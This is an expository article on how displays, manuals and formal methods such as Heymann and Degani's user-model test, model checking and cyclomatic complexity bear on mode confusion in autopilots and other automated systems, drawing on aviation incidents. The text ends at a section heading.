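# What explanation interfaces can and cannot make users understand about complex automated systems

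## How users come to misunderstand automated systems

An explanation interface is everything from which a user learns what an automated system is doing and why, including the displays, button labels, manual, training course, and any explanation the system generates of its own output. People who operate complex systems depend on it because they rarely see anything else. A pilot does not read the autopilot's code. Doctors who use diagnostic models are in the same position, as are office workers who give jobs to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. When users misunderstand a system, the right remedy may be to improve the explanation or to change the system, depending on what caused the misunderstanding. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where investigators reconstruct accidents in detail and pilots report smaller mishaps.

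On the evening of 24 July 2011, a Thai Airways Boeing 777 was descending towards Melbourne on autopilot. The crew had set a speed of 230 knots and a floor of 3,000 feet. At about 3,300 feet, the autopilot stopped flying to the chosen speed and began to follow an approach path calculated by the flight computer. The path was above the aircraft at that point, at 3,440 feet, so the autopilot raised the nose to level off and meet it. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Operational non-compliance involving Boeing 777-3D7, HS-TKD* (2013), the captain had not expected this and suspected a fault. Unsure whether the vertical navigation function would work again if he reselected it, he had the first officer switch to flight level change, a simpler setting that puts no limit on the rate of descent. The crew also set too low an altitude for that stage of the approach. The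 aircraft was near 1,000 feet, with about 12 km to go, when the tower controller ordered the crew to climb away.

The autopilot had worked as designed when it switched over to respect the 3,000-foot limit on that part of the approach. The captain's airline used vertical navigation for all approaches of this type, and he had flown two of them to the same runway in the previous six months, but he had never seen the autopilot do this. For the second attempt, he went back to the function he had suspected.

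### Modes, mental models and the two gulfs

A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to an input. Given the same target altitude, a 777 holds a speed in one descent mode and follows a calculated path in another. A mental model is a user's beliefs about how the system works, which the user relies on to predict what it will do next. Mode confusion occurs when the user is wrong about which mode the system is in or does not know what a mode will do. Automation surprise is the broader term in the aviation literature. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) defines it as a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour that the crew discover only once they notice something odd.

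Modes cause more trouble because they can change without a direct command. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, list two ways this happens. Some changes happen with no pilot action at all, for instance when overspeed protection cuts in. Others happen when the aircraft meets the condition for a mode the pilot armed earlier. The cockpit shows the new mode as a short letter code, such as "VNAV PTH", at the top of the main flight display. To tell from this code that the nose was about to come up, the Melbourne captain needed to know the rule for that mode and the height of the calculated path.

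Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, divide the user's difficulty into two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts, so the user has to work out how to make the system do what they want. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the system and the person's goals, so the user has to work out what the system is doing and whether that is what they wanted. Designers narrow the first gulf by matching commands to the way users think about the task, and the second with displays that present a good conceptual model of the system in a form people can take in quickly.

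Both gulfs appeared during Asiana Airlines flight 214's approach to San Francisco in July 2013. The pilot was too high and wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change, the same setting that the Melbourne crew had fallen back on, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude selected on the panel, which was a failure of execution. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle (the system that manages engine power) into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots monitoring the approach noticed the change, which was a failure of evaluation. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck a seawall, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* also attributes the crash to poor monitoring of airspeed, a late decision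 to abandon the landing, and fatigue, so mode confusion was one cause among several. Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, still treated mode confusion as central. In remarks reported by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, he said the pilot had expected the airplane to do something "that it wasn't designed to do".

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman argued that practice makes the gulfs feel easier to cross but does not close them. Their example is an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds he has already typed "dw". The command is still arbitrary, but he has memorised it. On this view, an experienced operator will be fluent in familiar situations but no better placed than a novice when something unfamiliar happens.

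### Surprise among trained pilots

The classic figures come from the first generation of airliners with computerised cockpits. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Wiener studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. Of almost 300 pilots, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them at times, and about 30% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. When Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Airbus A320 pilots in 1992, 67% and 40% agreed. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998), a NASA study of pilots' trouble with automated climbs and descents, reports both sets of figures.

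Incident reports provide similar evidence. Vakil and colleagues found 184 reports of mode surprise or confusion among those that flight crews filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1990 and 1994. According to Feary and colleagues, 46% of these reports involved mistakes in entering the flight plan, 20% a failure to detect or anticipate a mode change, 18% insufficient knowledge of the equipment, and 14% poor coordination between the pilots. About 30% of the reports fell under more than one heading. A real failure, such as a database error or broken hardware, contributed to 34%, so a good share of the surprises did not come from automation working as designed. Because reporting was voluntary, the count doesn't show how often such surprises occurred.

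These figures are old, and the pilots were often new to this kind of cockpit, but more experienced pilots later gave nearly the same answers. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, repeated 15 of Wiener's questions in 1998 with 562 pilots at another US airline, who had more than twice as much experience on the aircraft as Wiener's pilots. They still tended to agree that the automation surprised them, though slightly less than Wiener's pilots had. However, only about one in five of the pilots who received the questionnaire returned it. Answers to attitude questions may also partly repeat what pilots tell each other, because a later paper from the same project, *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, reports that pilots about to train on the A320 voiced the same worries whether or not they had ever flown an automated aircraft.

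That objection applies less to questions about recent events, which two newer surveys asked. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts found that 200 Dutch airline pilots met about three surprises a year each, rarely with serious consequences. In the most recent survey, Albano and colleagues questioned 145 Brazilian pilots in June 2021, most of them on the Boeing 737. The pilots reported an average of two mode confusions in the past year, though a third reported none. The modes they named most often belonged to vertical navigation, the function that had puzzled the Melbourne captain. The respondents were volunteers recalling a year from memory, so the average is rough. Still, two or three events per pilot per year, decades after the 757 entered service, is a lot of misunderstanding among people who train for this and are checked regularly.

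When automation surprises pilots, they often think it has malfunctioned. In the Dutch survey, 63% of those who described a recent event gave system malfunction as one of its causes. De Boer and Dekker infer from this that pilots lack understanding, because the equipment is very reliable. Nobody checked the aircraft for faults, but the inference fits what happened over Melbourne.

Asking pilots to explain what automation does is a more direct way to find out what they understand. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots short descriptions of automation that was working but behaved unexpectedly, and asked why it had happened. Of the questionnaires, 178 were complete enough to use. The researchers accepted an answer if it named a cause that could have produced the behaviour.

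| What the pilot saw | What explains it | Pilots whose every explanation was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flew through the radio beam that marks the approach | The turn was too tight for the speed, as it would be by hand | 83% |
| The climb continued after the pilot set a lower altitude | The autopilot was already capturing the earlier altitude and no longer accepted new ones | 49% |
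| The aircraft would not turn just after takeoff | The autopilot holds the takeoff track up to a certain height | 48% |
| The aircraft kept its old heading after a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| A correctly programmed descent missed an altitude restriction | The computer's calculation depends on position, speed and energy, and the pilot cannot see it | 21% |

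Pilots did well where the autopilot had to solve the same problem they would when flying by hand, and badly where the answer depended on stored data and hidden calculations. Neither flight hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well. Fewer than 5% of these pilots rated their own knowledge of automation as small. Albano and colleagues, however, found that pilots with more hours reported fewer confusions. The two results come from different groups, but they can both be true if pilots learn over time to avoid confusing situations without learning the rules that produce them.

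### Three causes of misunderstanding

Mauro and colleagues' scenarios differ in what stood in the pilot's way, and the same differences turn up in ordinary software.

Sometimes the system shows the information badly. A user types a password three times and fails each time because Caps Lock is on. The keyboard has a light that shows this, but the user is looking at the screen, where every character appears as a dot. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman describe a subtler case in which an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but the gauge shows only the current level. The operator has to watch the gauge and work out the rate mentally. Adding a gauge that shows the rate solves the problem without changing the tank.

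Sometimes the system does not show the information at all. In some text editors, the Insert key switches typing from adding characters to overwriting them. If nothing on the screen marks the switch, a user who presses the key by accident finds out only after overwriting text. The missed altitude restriction in the pilots' questionnaire is a similar case. The flight computer calculates whether the aircraft can meet the restriction, but it does not always show a warning when the aircraft cannot.

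The remaining cause is behaviour too irregular to describe both briefly and accurately. A spreadsheet may turn "3-4" into a date but leave "34-56" unchanged, and in many other cases the result depends on the numbers, the format of the cell and the computer's regional settings. The simple rule that things that look like dates become dates is sometimes wrong, and nobody filling in a column of figures will consult the complete rules. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward describe a similar problem with autopilots, whose logic diagrams run to dozens of pages. Much of the complexity is there to handle conditions that rarely occur, and the whole system is probably too complex for even its engineers to understand easily, so pilots rely on their own simplified models.

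A presentation fault is a source of misunderstanding that can be removed by changing what users see or learn, without changing the system's behaviour. Bad displays and missing displays are both presentation faults. A structural fault is a source of misunderstanding in the behaviour itself, and no explanation short enough for users to apply can remove it. Users must be able to apply the explanation while using the system, and a pilot who has studied a page of rules in a classroom may still be unable to work through it at 3,000 feet in the rain.

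After an incident, it is hard to tell whether users misunderstood a system because it was too complex or because it was poorly explained. In its finding on Asiana 214, the NTSB cited both the "complexities" of the autothrottle and autopilot and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training. After Melbourne, Thai Airways reviewed its training and gave crews more information about the autopilot, treating the event as a failure of explanation. Taken alone, it probably was one, since a single sentence would have covered it: "if you are below the calculated path near an altitude limit, the nose will come up." But such a sentence can be written after almost any incident, and a manual would have to include all of them, even those for situations that no crew has met yet. For some systems, a formal test can find such gaps in advance by comparing a description of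 the machine with a description of what its users see.

In *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (November 2025), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, asked for manuals detailed enough for pilots to avoid automation surprises, and for training that is not burdensome. Both requests are reasonable, but a manufacturer can meet both only if the system behaves regularly enough for a short explanation to be accurate.

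### Systems whose rules nobody wrote

An autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, so a full explanation of its behaviour exists. When a pilot asks why the nose came up, an engineer can find the lines of code responsible. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developers of a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, choose a general structure and collect images with known diagnoses. A training procedure then adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's outputs match the diagnoses. Anyone with the file can read every setting, but they won't find a rule that a certain shadow suggests pneumonia.

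An explanation of a learned model's output is therefore an inference about what the model did. It is usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produces it after the fact. Its errors can be hard to catch. An engineer can check a manual against the code, but to check an explanation of a learned model, researchers have to experiment, for example by removing the shadow from the image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output.

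Like a pilot, the user of a learned model can be misled by a poor display, by information that isn't displayed, or by irregular behaviour. The user can also be misled by an explanation that is clear and seems complete but is false. A false explanation is a presentation fault only if there is a true one short enough to use, and for a learned model there may not be.

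## A formal test of whether a display tells users enough

Around 2000, Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a way to check, before anyone operates a machine, whether its display and manual give users enough information. The test is whether a user who remembers the whole manual, watches the display constantly and never makes a slip could always tell what the machine is doing and what it will do next. If not, real users won't manage it by trying harder, and the display, the manual or the machine has to change. The method does not cover colours, fonts or the placing of dials.

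### Machine, task, interface and user model

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, begin with a machine model, which lists the system's actual states and the events that move it between them. The user triggers some events, for example by pressing a button, and others happen automatically. The machine must be deterministic, meaning that a given event in a given state always has the same result, and the analyst must know every state and event. Autopilots come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, say that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in automatic flight control systems. Such statements, for example a rule about what a button does in cruise, translate easily into states and events.

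The next element is the user's task, which the analyst describes by grouping the machine's states into classes that the user must tell apart. For instance, a user may need to know whether an autopilot is climbing or holding altitude, but not which internal calculation it is running. The display can hide any difference within a class, as long as the user can still tell which class the machine is in and which one it will enter next.

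The method defines the interface narrowly, as the controls and the display. The interface determines which events the user can trigger and which the user can observe. A display may show some automatic events individually, group others together and leave out the rest.

The last element is the user model, the simplified description of the machine that the display and manual together give the user. It is a document, and an analyst can draw it as a diagram like the one for the machine. A user's mental model may differ from it, because people misread manuals and forget them. The method takes the machine and the task as given and checks whether the interface and the user model are good enough for them.

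The analyst runs the machine model and the user model side by side on the same events and examines every pair of states they can reach together. Three kinds of pair count as failures. In an error state, the user model puts the machine in the wrong class, so a user who follows the manual perfectly believes something false. In a restricting state, the machine can make a mode change that is missing from the user model, so the user could trigger it without knowing it exists. In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make at that point, such as when the manual describes a button that does nothing. The interface is correct if none of these states can occur. These criteria come from the version of the method published in *Human Factors* in 2007. The earlier report had error states and "blocking" states, in which the machine makes a visible change that the user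 model does not include.

### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani's report uses the example of a vehicle transmission with three speeds, Low, Medium and High, which the driver selects with a lever. Within each speed, the transmission shifts by itself between settings for different levels of torque, or turning force. It has eight states in total: three in Low, two in Medium and three in High. It starts in low-1, one of the Low states. The driver has to know which speed the transmission is in and which speed the next lever movement will select.

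| State | Automatic upshift leads to | Lever up leads to | Lever down leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| low-1 | low-2 | Medium | – |
| low-2 | low-3 | Medium | – |
| low-3 | – | High | – |
| medium-1 | medium-2 | High | Low |
| medium-2 | – | High | Low |
| high-1 | high-2 | – | Medium |
| high-2 | high-3 | – | Medium |
| high-3 | – | – | Medium |

Automatic downshifts reverse the upshifts. Both Medium states drop to the same Low state when the driver pulls the lever, and all the High states drop to the same Medium state.

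The obvious display has three indicators, one for each speed. It always shows the current speed correctly, and it lets the driver predict the result of every lever movement except one. Pushing the lever up from Low leads to Medium if the transmission is in low-1 or low-2, and to High if it is in low-3. The display looks the same in all three states, so a manual that gives only one result will sometimes be wrong.

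A designer who noticed this might split Low into two indicators, Low-1 and Low-2. The first automatic upshift switches the display from Low-1 to Low-2, and the manual explains that pushing the lever up leads to Medium from Low-1 and to High from Low-2. This display is incorrect, even though it has two indicators for the two possible results, because the machine and the user model can disagree after just two events. The transmission starts in low-1 and the display shows Low-1. An automatic upshift takes the machine to low-2 and the display to Low-2. When the driver then pushes the lever up, the machine goes to medium-1, while the user model goes to High. The pair "medium-1, High" is an error state.

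Designers who keep proposing and testing displays might never find a correct one, and the first correct one they find might be more complicated than necessary. Heymann and Degani therefore compute the smallest correct user models directly from the machine and the task. Their algorithm looks for compatible states, which the user never needs to tell apart. Two states are compatible if they belong to the same class and no sequence of events possible from both leads to different classes.

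The eight states form 28 pairs. The algorithm first marks as incompatible the 21 pairs whose states belong to different speeds, which leaves three pairs in Low, one in Medium and three in High. It then goes through the remaining pairs repeatedly, and marks a pair if some event takes its two states to a pair already marked.

On the first pass, the algorithm marks the pairs low-1/low-3 and low-2/low-3, because pushing the lever up takes one state in each pair to Medium and the other to High. It leaves low-1/low-2 unmarked, since the lever takes both states to Medium. It marks that pair on the second pass, because an automatic upshift would take low-1 to low-2 and low-2 to low-3, and low-2/low-3 is already marked. A further pass marks no new pairs. Four compatible pairs are left: the two Medium states, and the three possible pairs of High states.

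The algorithm then merges compatible states into the largest groups it can. Here it combines the two Medium states into one and the three High states into another, but keeps the three Low states separate. The smallest correct user model therefore has five states. Running it alongside the machine produces no failures.

Low-1 and low-2 have to stay separate because the machine model treats every automatic upshift as the same event. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011) reuse the example in *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators* and assume that the driver can only hear these shifts, so the driver has to count them to know when the transmission has reached low-3. If the transmission reported the shift into low-3 as a separate event, low-1 and low-2 would become compatible, and a display with four indicators would be enough. The faulty display had the right number of indicators,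 but it switched from one to the other a shift too early.

Other machines may have several smallest user models. Heymann and Degani also reduce an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to a user model with five states and 16 transitions, and one of the original states belongs to two of the five groups. When groups overlap, the designer may have a choice between equally small models. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that the results are not always intuitive or easy to relate to the underlying system. A five-state diagram whose states correspond to nothing the user recognises could be harder to learn than a larger one that follows the machine's parts. The algorithm minimises the number of states without accounting for how easy the model is to learn.

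### An altitude that no display shows

The transmission is a textbook example, but Degani and Heymann found the same kind of gap in an airliner's autopilot. In an incident a crew reported to NASA, the aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when air traffic control told the pilots to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude, but the autopilot had already switched to Capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No altitude warning sounded. The pilots noticed only when the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

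Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. Before it reaches 9,000, the autopilot automatically switches to Capture, at a height that depends partly on the rate of climb. Say this happens at 7,000 feet, and at 8,500 the pilot receives a new clearance and enters a lower altitude. If the pilot enters 8,000, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off. If the pilot enters 6,000, the autopilot abandons the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely at its current rate. The autopilot accepts an altitude the aircraft has already passed only if it is above the height where the capture began.

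Since the altitude at which the capture begins varies, the same entry can have opposite results. Suppose a pilot is climbing through 9,000 feet towards 10,000 and enters 8,000. The aircraft will descend if the capture began at 7,500 feet, but it will climb without limit if the capture began at 8,500.

According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor ground school covered this rule, and pilots did not know it. Adding it to the manual would correct the user model, but knowing the rule would not help pilots predict the aircraft's behavior, because no display shows in advance the height at which the capture will begin. The switch happens automatically, so a pilot who wanted that figure would have to read the altitude at the instant the mode changed, and the figure is not shown afterwards.

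This is why they claim that training, manuals and greater alertness cannot adequately solve such problems. But showing the height at which the capture began would not help pilots who had never learned why it matters, because the display and the user model have to fit each other. Both of the remedies they offer change the display. One shows the height and lets the pilot work out the consequence. The other indicates whether the autopilot will capture the altitude the pilot has entered, so the pilot doesn't have to work it out. They also mention redesigning the autopilot's behaviour but do not pursue it.

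The claim holds for prediction, but it is a little too strong as practical advice, because a manual can teach a precaution instead of a rule. An airline could tell its pilots that after changing the altitude in Capture mode they should assume nothing and watch the altimeter until the aircraft levels off. That would probably prevent some violations even if no one could predict what the autopilot would do. But pilots would have to remember the precaution at a busy moment, and in the reported incident two pilots failed to notice a climb of 2,000 feet.

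The hidden altitude is a presentation fault, since adding an indicator would fix it. It also shows that revising the manual, the cheapest remedy, does not fix every presentation fault. Airlines can revise a manual in weeks, while a new cockpit indicator requires new equipment or software, so it is always tempting to treat a display fault as a gap in training.

### Searching for surprises by computer

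One person can check a diagram with eight states by hand. For larger systems, engineers use model checking, in which a program explores every state that a formally described system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated requirement. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this method to an automation surprise that airline crews had encountered during two-hour missions in NASA's DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

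One captain had selected an altitude of 5,000 feet and armed altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at that altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how quickly the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, but now it cancelled the levelling-off. With capture disarmed, nothing was set to end the climb, and the aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the button to hold altitude. The display had shown no sign of the danger except that a short code went blank.

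Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for the vertical mode and one for whether capture was armed. He then added a plausible mental model in which capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. He required the mental model to count capture as armed exactly when the autopilot was either set to capture the altitude or already levelling off. A program called Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb.

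Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had found the same problem by reading through a formal description of the autopilot, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby put their repair into his model, the program found that a pilot who pressed altitude hold on the way up would now disarm capture without expecting to. He reversed that part of the repair, and the program found a third surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off, capture would be disarmed but the aircraft would level off anyway. The search found no further mismatch after he also made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage. Changing a machine to suit its users can evidently create new misunderstandings, which would be easy to miss without an exhaustive search. These findings are about the model, however, and Rushby did not know how closely it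 matched the real autopilots.

He also made the imagined pilot forgetful by adding an event that could flip the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. The program found many errors. He then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. With this change, the pilot's belief was correct following each action, however often it had flipped before. This is a good argument for displays that let users recover what they have forgotten, but it assumes that the pilot always looks at the light. Rushby acknowledges that the approach leaves out excessive demands on attention and difficulty recalling the right mental model.

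Model checking also works outside aviation. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes how Campos and Harrison checked an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. Three messages on the top line of the pump's screen indicated that medicine was flowing. Campos and Harrison tested whether one of these messages appeared when, and only when, the pump was delivering medicine. The pump failed the check because pressing a function key could replace the message while medicine continued to flow. The check found this fault without a nurse having to make a mistake, but the review points out that such a check cannot establish that a nurse would actually be confused.

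The main technical obstacle is the size of the model. Each component that analysts add multiplies the number of combinations the program must explore, and the program can run out of time or memory. Continuous quantities such as speed are even harder to handle. When Bolton and colleagues wrote, the available techniques could handle no more than about half a dozen of them. Analysts simplify their models to get round this, as Rushby did when he replaced the aircraft's height with two events, nearing the altitude and reaching it. Sometimes the simplification removes the problem they are looking for. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which the speed protection of an Airbus surprised the crew. Model checking alone had difficulty with this case, and the researchers combined it with simulation.

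### How small a correct explanation can be

A correct display can restore information that users were missing. Heymann and Degani's algorithm also points to a limit on simplification, because it produces user models that cannot be reduced further. With the events as they define them, a correct user model of the transmission needs at least five states, however well the manual is written. This suggests, though the algorithm itself does not show it, that the smallest correct user model sets the minimum that users must keep track of with the display's help. Better explanations can reduce what users track to that minimum, but only a change to the machine or the task can lower it.

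In the transmission example, reporting the shift into low-3 separately reduces the five states to four, because this tells the driver about an event they couldn't otherwise detect. No adequate display can have fewer than four, since low-3 responds to the lever differently from the other Low states. If an engineer changed the machine so that pushing the lever up from low-3 led to Medium, all the Low states would become compatible and three indicators would be enough. The original display would also be adequate if drivers needed only to read the current speed, not predict the next one.

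However, asking the user to distinguish less may not reduce the number of states needed. Suppose the driver had to distinguish only Low from "not Low", now and after any further movements of the lever. All five states would still be necessary, because one pull of the lever leads from Medium to Low but from High only to Medium, so the driver would also have to distinguish Medium from High.

Combéfis and colleagues computed such minimums for several machines with a different method. Their program generates a user model, searches for a sequence of events on which the model fails, and uses the failure to improve the next model. They count a model as correct if it gives the user what they call full control, meaning that the user always knows exactly which commands the machine will accept and is prepared for anything it may visibly do. For the transmission, they found the same five states.

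| Machine | States in the machine model | States in the smallest user model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle transmission | 8 | 5 |
| Air conditioner | 154 | 27 |
| Video recorder, simple version | 20 | 2 |
| Video recorder, tracking the remaining tape | 3,352 | 2 |
| Alarm clock | 42 | 5 |
| Alarm clock, wider range of times | 1,734 | 5 |

The number of internal states in a machine is a poor predictor of how many its users must track. The video recorder has thousands of states, but its user model needs only two, because the recorder accepts every command at any time once it is on. The air conditioner has far fewer internal states, but its user model needs 27. A complicated machine can have a short, accurate explanation if its complications never affect what the user can do with it. These figures depend on the standard of full control, which concerns which commands are available. The two-state model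 of the video recorder therefore doesn't include how much tape is left, and a user who needed to know that would need a larger model or a gauge.

In the worst case, no user model of any size is correct. Combéfis and colleagues changed the transmission so that the driver could no longer observe the shift from low-2 to low-3. After one audible upshift, the transmission may be in either state. Pushing the lever up leads to Medium or High, and pulling it down once leads to Low or Medium, so the driver can't tell whether the lever will go down a second time. Their program failed to build a user model and returned a sequence of events that revealed the conflict. A designer could use that sequence to find which event the display needs to show. The autopilot's hidden altitude is the same type of fault, and no manual could have made up for the missing information there either.

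Rushby suggested using the size of the simplest adequate mental model to measure the load on an operator. If the model needs many states, he wrote, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. This is close to the idea of a structural fault, where the floor is higher than what users can apply while they work. But neither his paper nor the algorithm specifies how many states are too many, and the count alone is a crude measure. Five states that a display shows as five lamps are easier to handle than three that a driver has to work out by listening. Twenty-seven states that follow a regular pattern may also be easier to learn than eight that do not. The floor shows which distinctions an explanation cannot leave out, but experiments with users are needed to find out whether people can cope with them. The irregularity of real autopilots must also be measured on the autopilots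 themselves.

### Real users and learned models

Failing the test is strong evidence against an interface if the machine model is accurate, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour because it shows only that an ideal user could succeed. In their review, Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to run mentally, so a tidy diagram of states matches them poorly. They also found little or no work on using these analyses to measure workload, timing or trust, and they recommend combining formal checks with simulation and experiments with people.

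Some researchers have tried to model less ideal users. Javaux, whose work the review describes, started with everything an operator would need to know about an autopilot and let the rarely used parts fade, because he assumed that people lose knowledge they seldom practise. The faded version led to mode confusion in rare conditions, when surprised pilots also have the least experience to fall back on. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017), in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, studied how people can learn to interact safely with large systems, since a correct user model doesn't help operators who haven't learned it. More recently, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used a learning algorithm to derive coarse diagrams of human behaviour itself, to help design systems in which people and automation share control.

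The method does not transfer directly to learned models, because it starts from a complete list of states and events, which nobody can write for them. A model that reads chest X-rays has no modes that an engineer could name. The user's task is also different. A doctor mainly needs to know whether the diagnosis is right, and the program has no internal state labelled "wrong" for a display to reveal. The method can still be useful for the ordinary software around a learned model. An AI agent may have one setting in which it asks permission before acting and another in which it acts without asking, and an analyst can check whether users can always tell which is on.

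## When the system's own behaviour is the obstacle

Heymann and Degani's test shows how much the users of a given machine have to keep track of, but not why they have to keep track of so much. For autopilots, part of the reason is historical. Vakil and Hansman (2000) argue in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* that engineers built up airliner autopilots one function at a time for over thirty years, until no consistent overall model was left for pilots to learn.

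### Autopilots that grew by addition

Each basic autopilot mode is a separate controller that steers the aircraft towards a target, such as an altitude or a rate of descent. When engineers wanted a new capability, they added another mode and mostly kept the old ones. For climbs and descents, the autopilot of the Boeing 727 (1964) could do little more than hold an altitude or follow the glide slope, the radio beam down to the runway. The 747 could also hold an airspeed and level off at a selected altitude. By 1983 the 757 had flight level change, separate modes for touching down and for abandoning a landing, and a vertical navigation function with three modes of its own.

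Each added mode also increases the number of possible changes from one mode to another. Five modes allow up to 20 such changes, and ten allow up to 90. Designers rule many of these out, but for each one they permit, they must decide what triggers it and what target the next mode starts with.

Vakil and Hansman searched the manuals of nine airliner types and interviewed pilots, but found no consistent model behind these decisions. The avionics manufacturers they contacted could not supply a functional model or a logic diagram. The documents submitted to the US regulator described the implementation in detail but gave no overall picture. Some engineers may still have had such a model in mind, but that would not have helped a pilot who never saw it.

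The exceptions often have good reasons. On the 737, pressing the altitude hold button levels the aircraft off in most situations, but does nothing while the autopilot is tracking the glide slope. On more advanced Boeings, the other mode buttons stop working in approach mode until the pilot switches the autopilot off. This protects the crew from a stray button press close to the ground, but a pilot who engages approach mode by accident faces a panel that seems dead. Together, though, the exceptions stop pilots from applying what they learned in one part of the system to the rest.

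Vakil and Hansman ran a small preliminary experiment with two calculators to test whether consistency makes a machine easier to predict. One used Reverse Polish notation, in which the user always enters the numbers before the operation. The other was an ordinary four-function calculator, which is less consistent. People predicted the Reverse Polish calculator's behaviour more accurately, although it is less familiar.

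### Counting the paths through a mode change

Vakil and Hansman compared mode changes using cyclomatic complexity, a software engineering measure that McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a diagram of decisions. For a mode change, each path represents a set of checks that a pilot would have to make to know whether the change will happen. This measure scores a single mode change, whereas the size of the smallest correct user model is the number of states that users must tell apart across the whole machine.

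The analyst draws a point for the starting mode, one for each condition and one for each possible end state. An end state is a mode together with its target, so levelling off at two different altitudes counts as two end states. Arrows show where the system goes when a condition is true or false. The score is

v = e − n + (t + 1)

where e is the number of arrows, n the number of points and t the number of end states.

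Suppose an autopilot leaves mode X for mode Y if condition A or condition B is true. The diagram has four points: X, A, B and Y. Two arrows lead from X, one to each condition. From each condition, one arrow leads to Y if the condition is true and another leads back to X if it is false. That makes six arrows and one end state, so v = 6 − 4 + 2 = 4. If the change required both conditions, the diagram would be a chain in which X leads to A, A leads to B or back to X, and B leads to Y or back to X.

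| Rule for the change from X to Y | Points | Arrows | End states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| A or B | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Analysts can calculate the score without drawing the diagram by adding up the conditions, the extra branches created by each "or", and the end states. Switching from lateral navigation, in which the autopilot follows the stored route, to a heading selected by the pilot has one condition, a button press, and one end state, so it scores 2. On the MD-11, a three-engined airliner, the change from altitude capture back to vertical speed mode has seven conditions, one extra branch and two end states, so it scores 10.

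Vakil and Hansman acknowledge that the same behaviour can get different scores, because any "and" can be rewritten using "or" and "not". The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. To deal with this, they scored every mode change from the airline's operating manual, at the manual's level of detail.

They then asked pilots on the web to name up to three mode changes they found most complicated, and 93 replied. Vertical modes made up 70% of those named, and the most frequently named change was from flight level change to altitude capture. Vakil and Hansman had detailed enough manuals to score 29 of the answers, from the Boeing 737, the Boeing 757 and the Airbus A320. These averaged 6.45, compared with 3.91 for 33 ordinary, non-emergency mode changes on the 737 and 757. The difference on those two aircraft was statistically significant.

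The survey only roughly supports the measure. Pilots also rated how much harder their chosen changes were than two simple ones, but among the difficult changes these ratings were unrelated to the scores. Vakil and Hansman suggest that pilots based their ratings on their own understanding of the autopilot rather than the manual's description. The respondents were volunteers, and they may have named altitude changes partly because they make them on every flight. The manuals also left out some of the rules, so it is doubtful that the scores captured all the complexity pilots faced.

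### Turning the altitude knob

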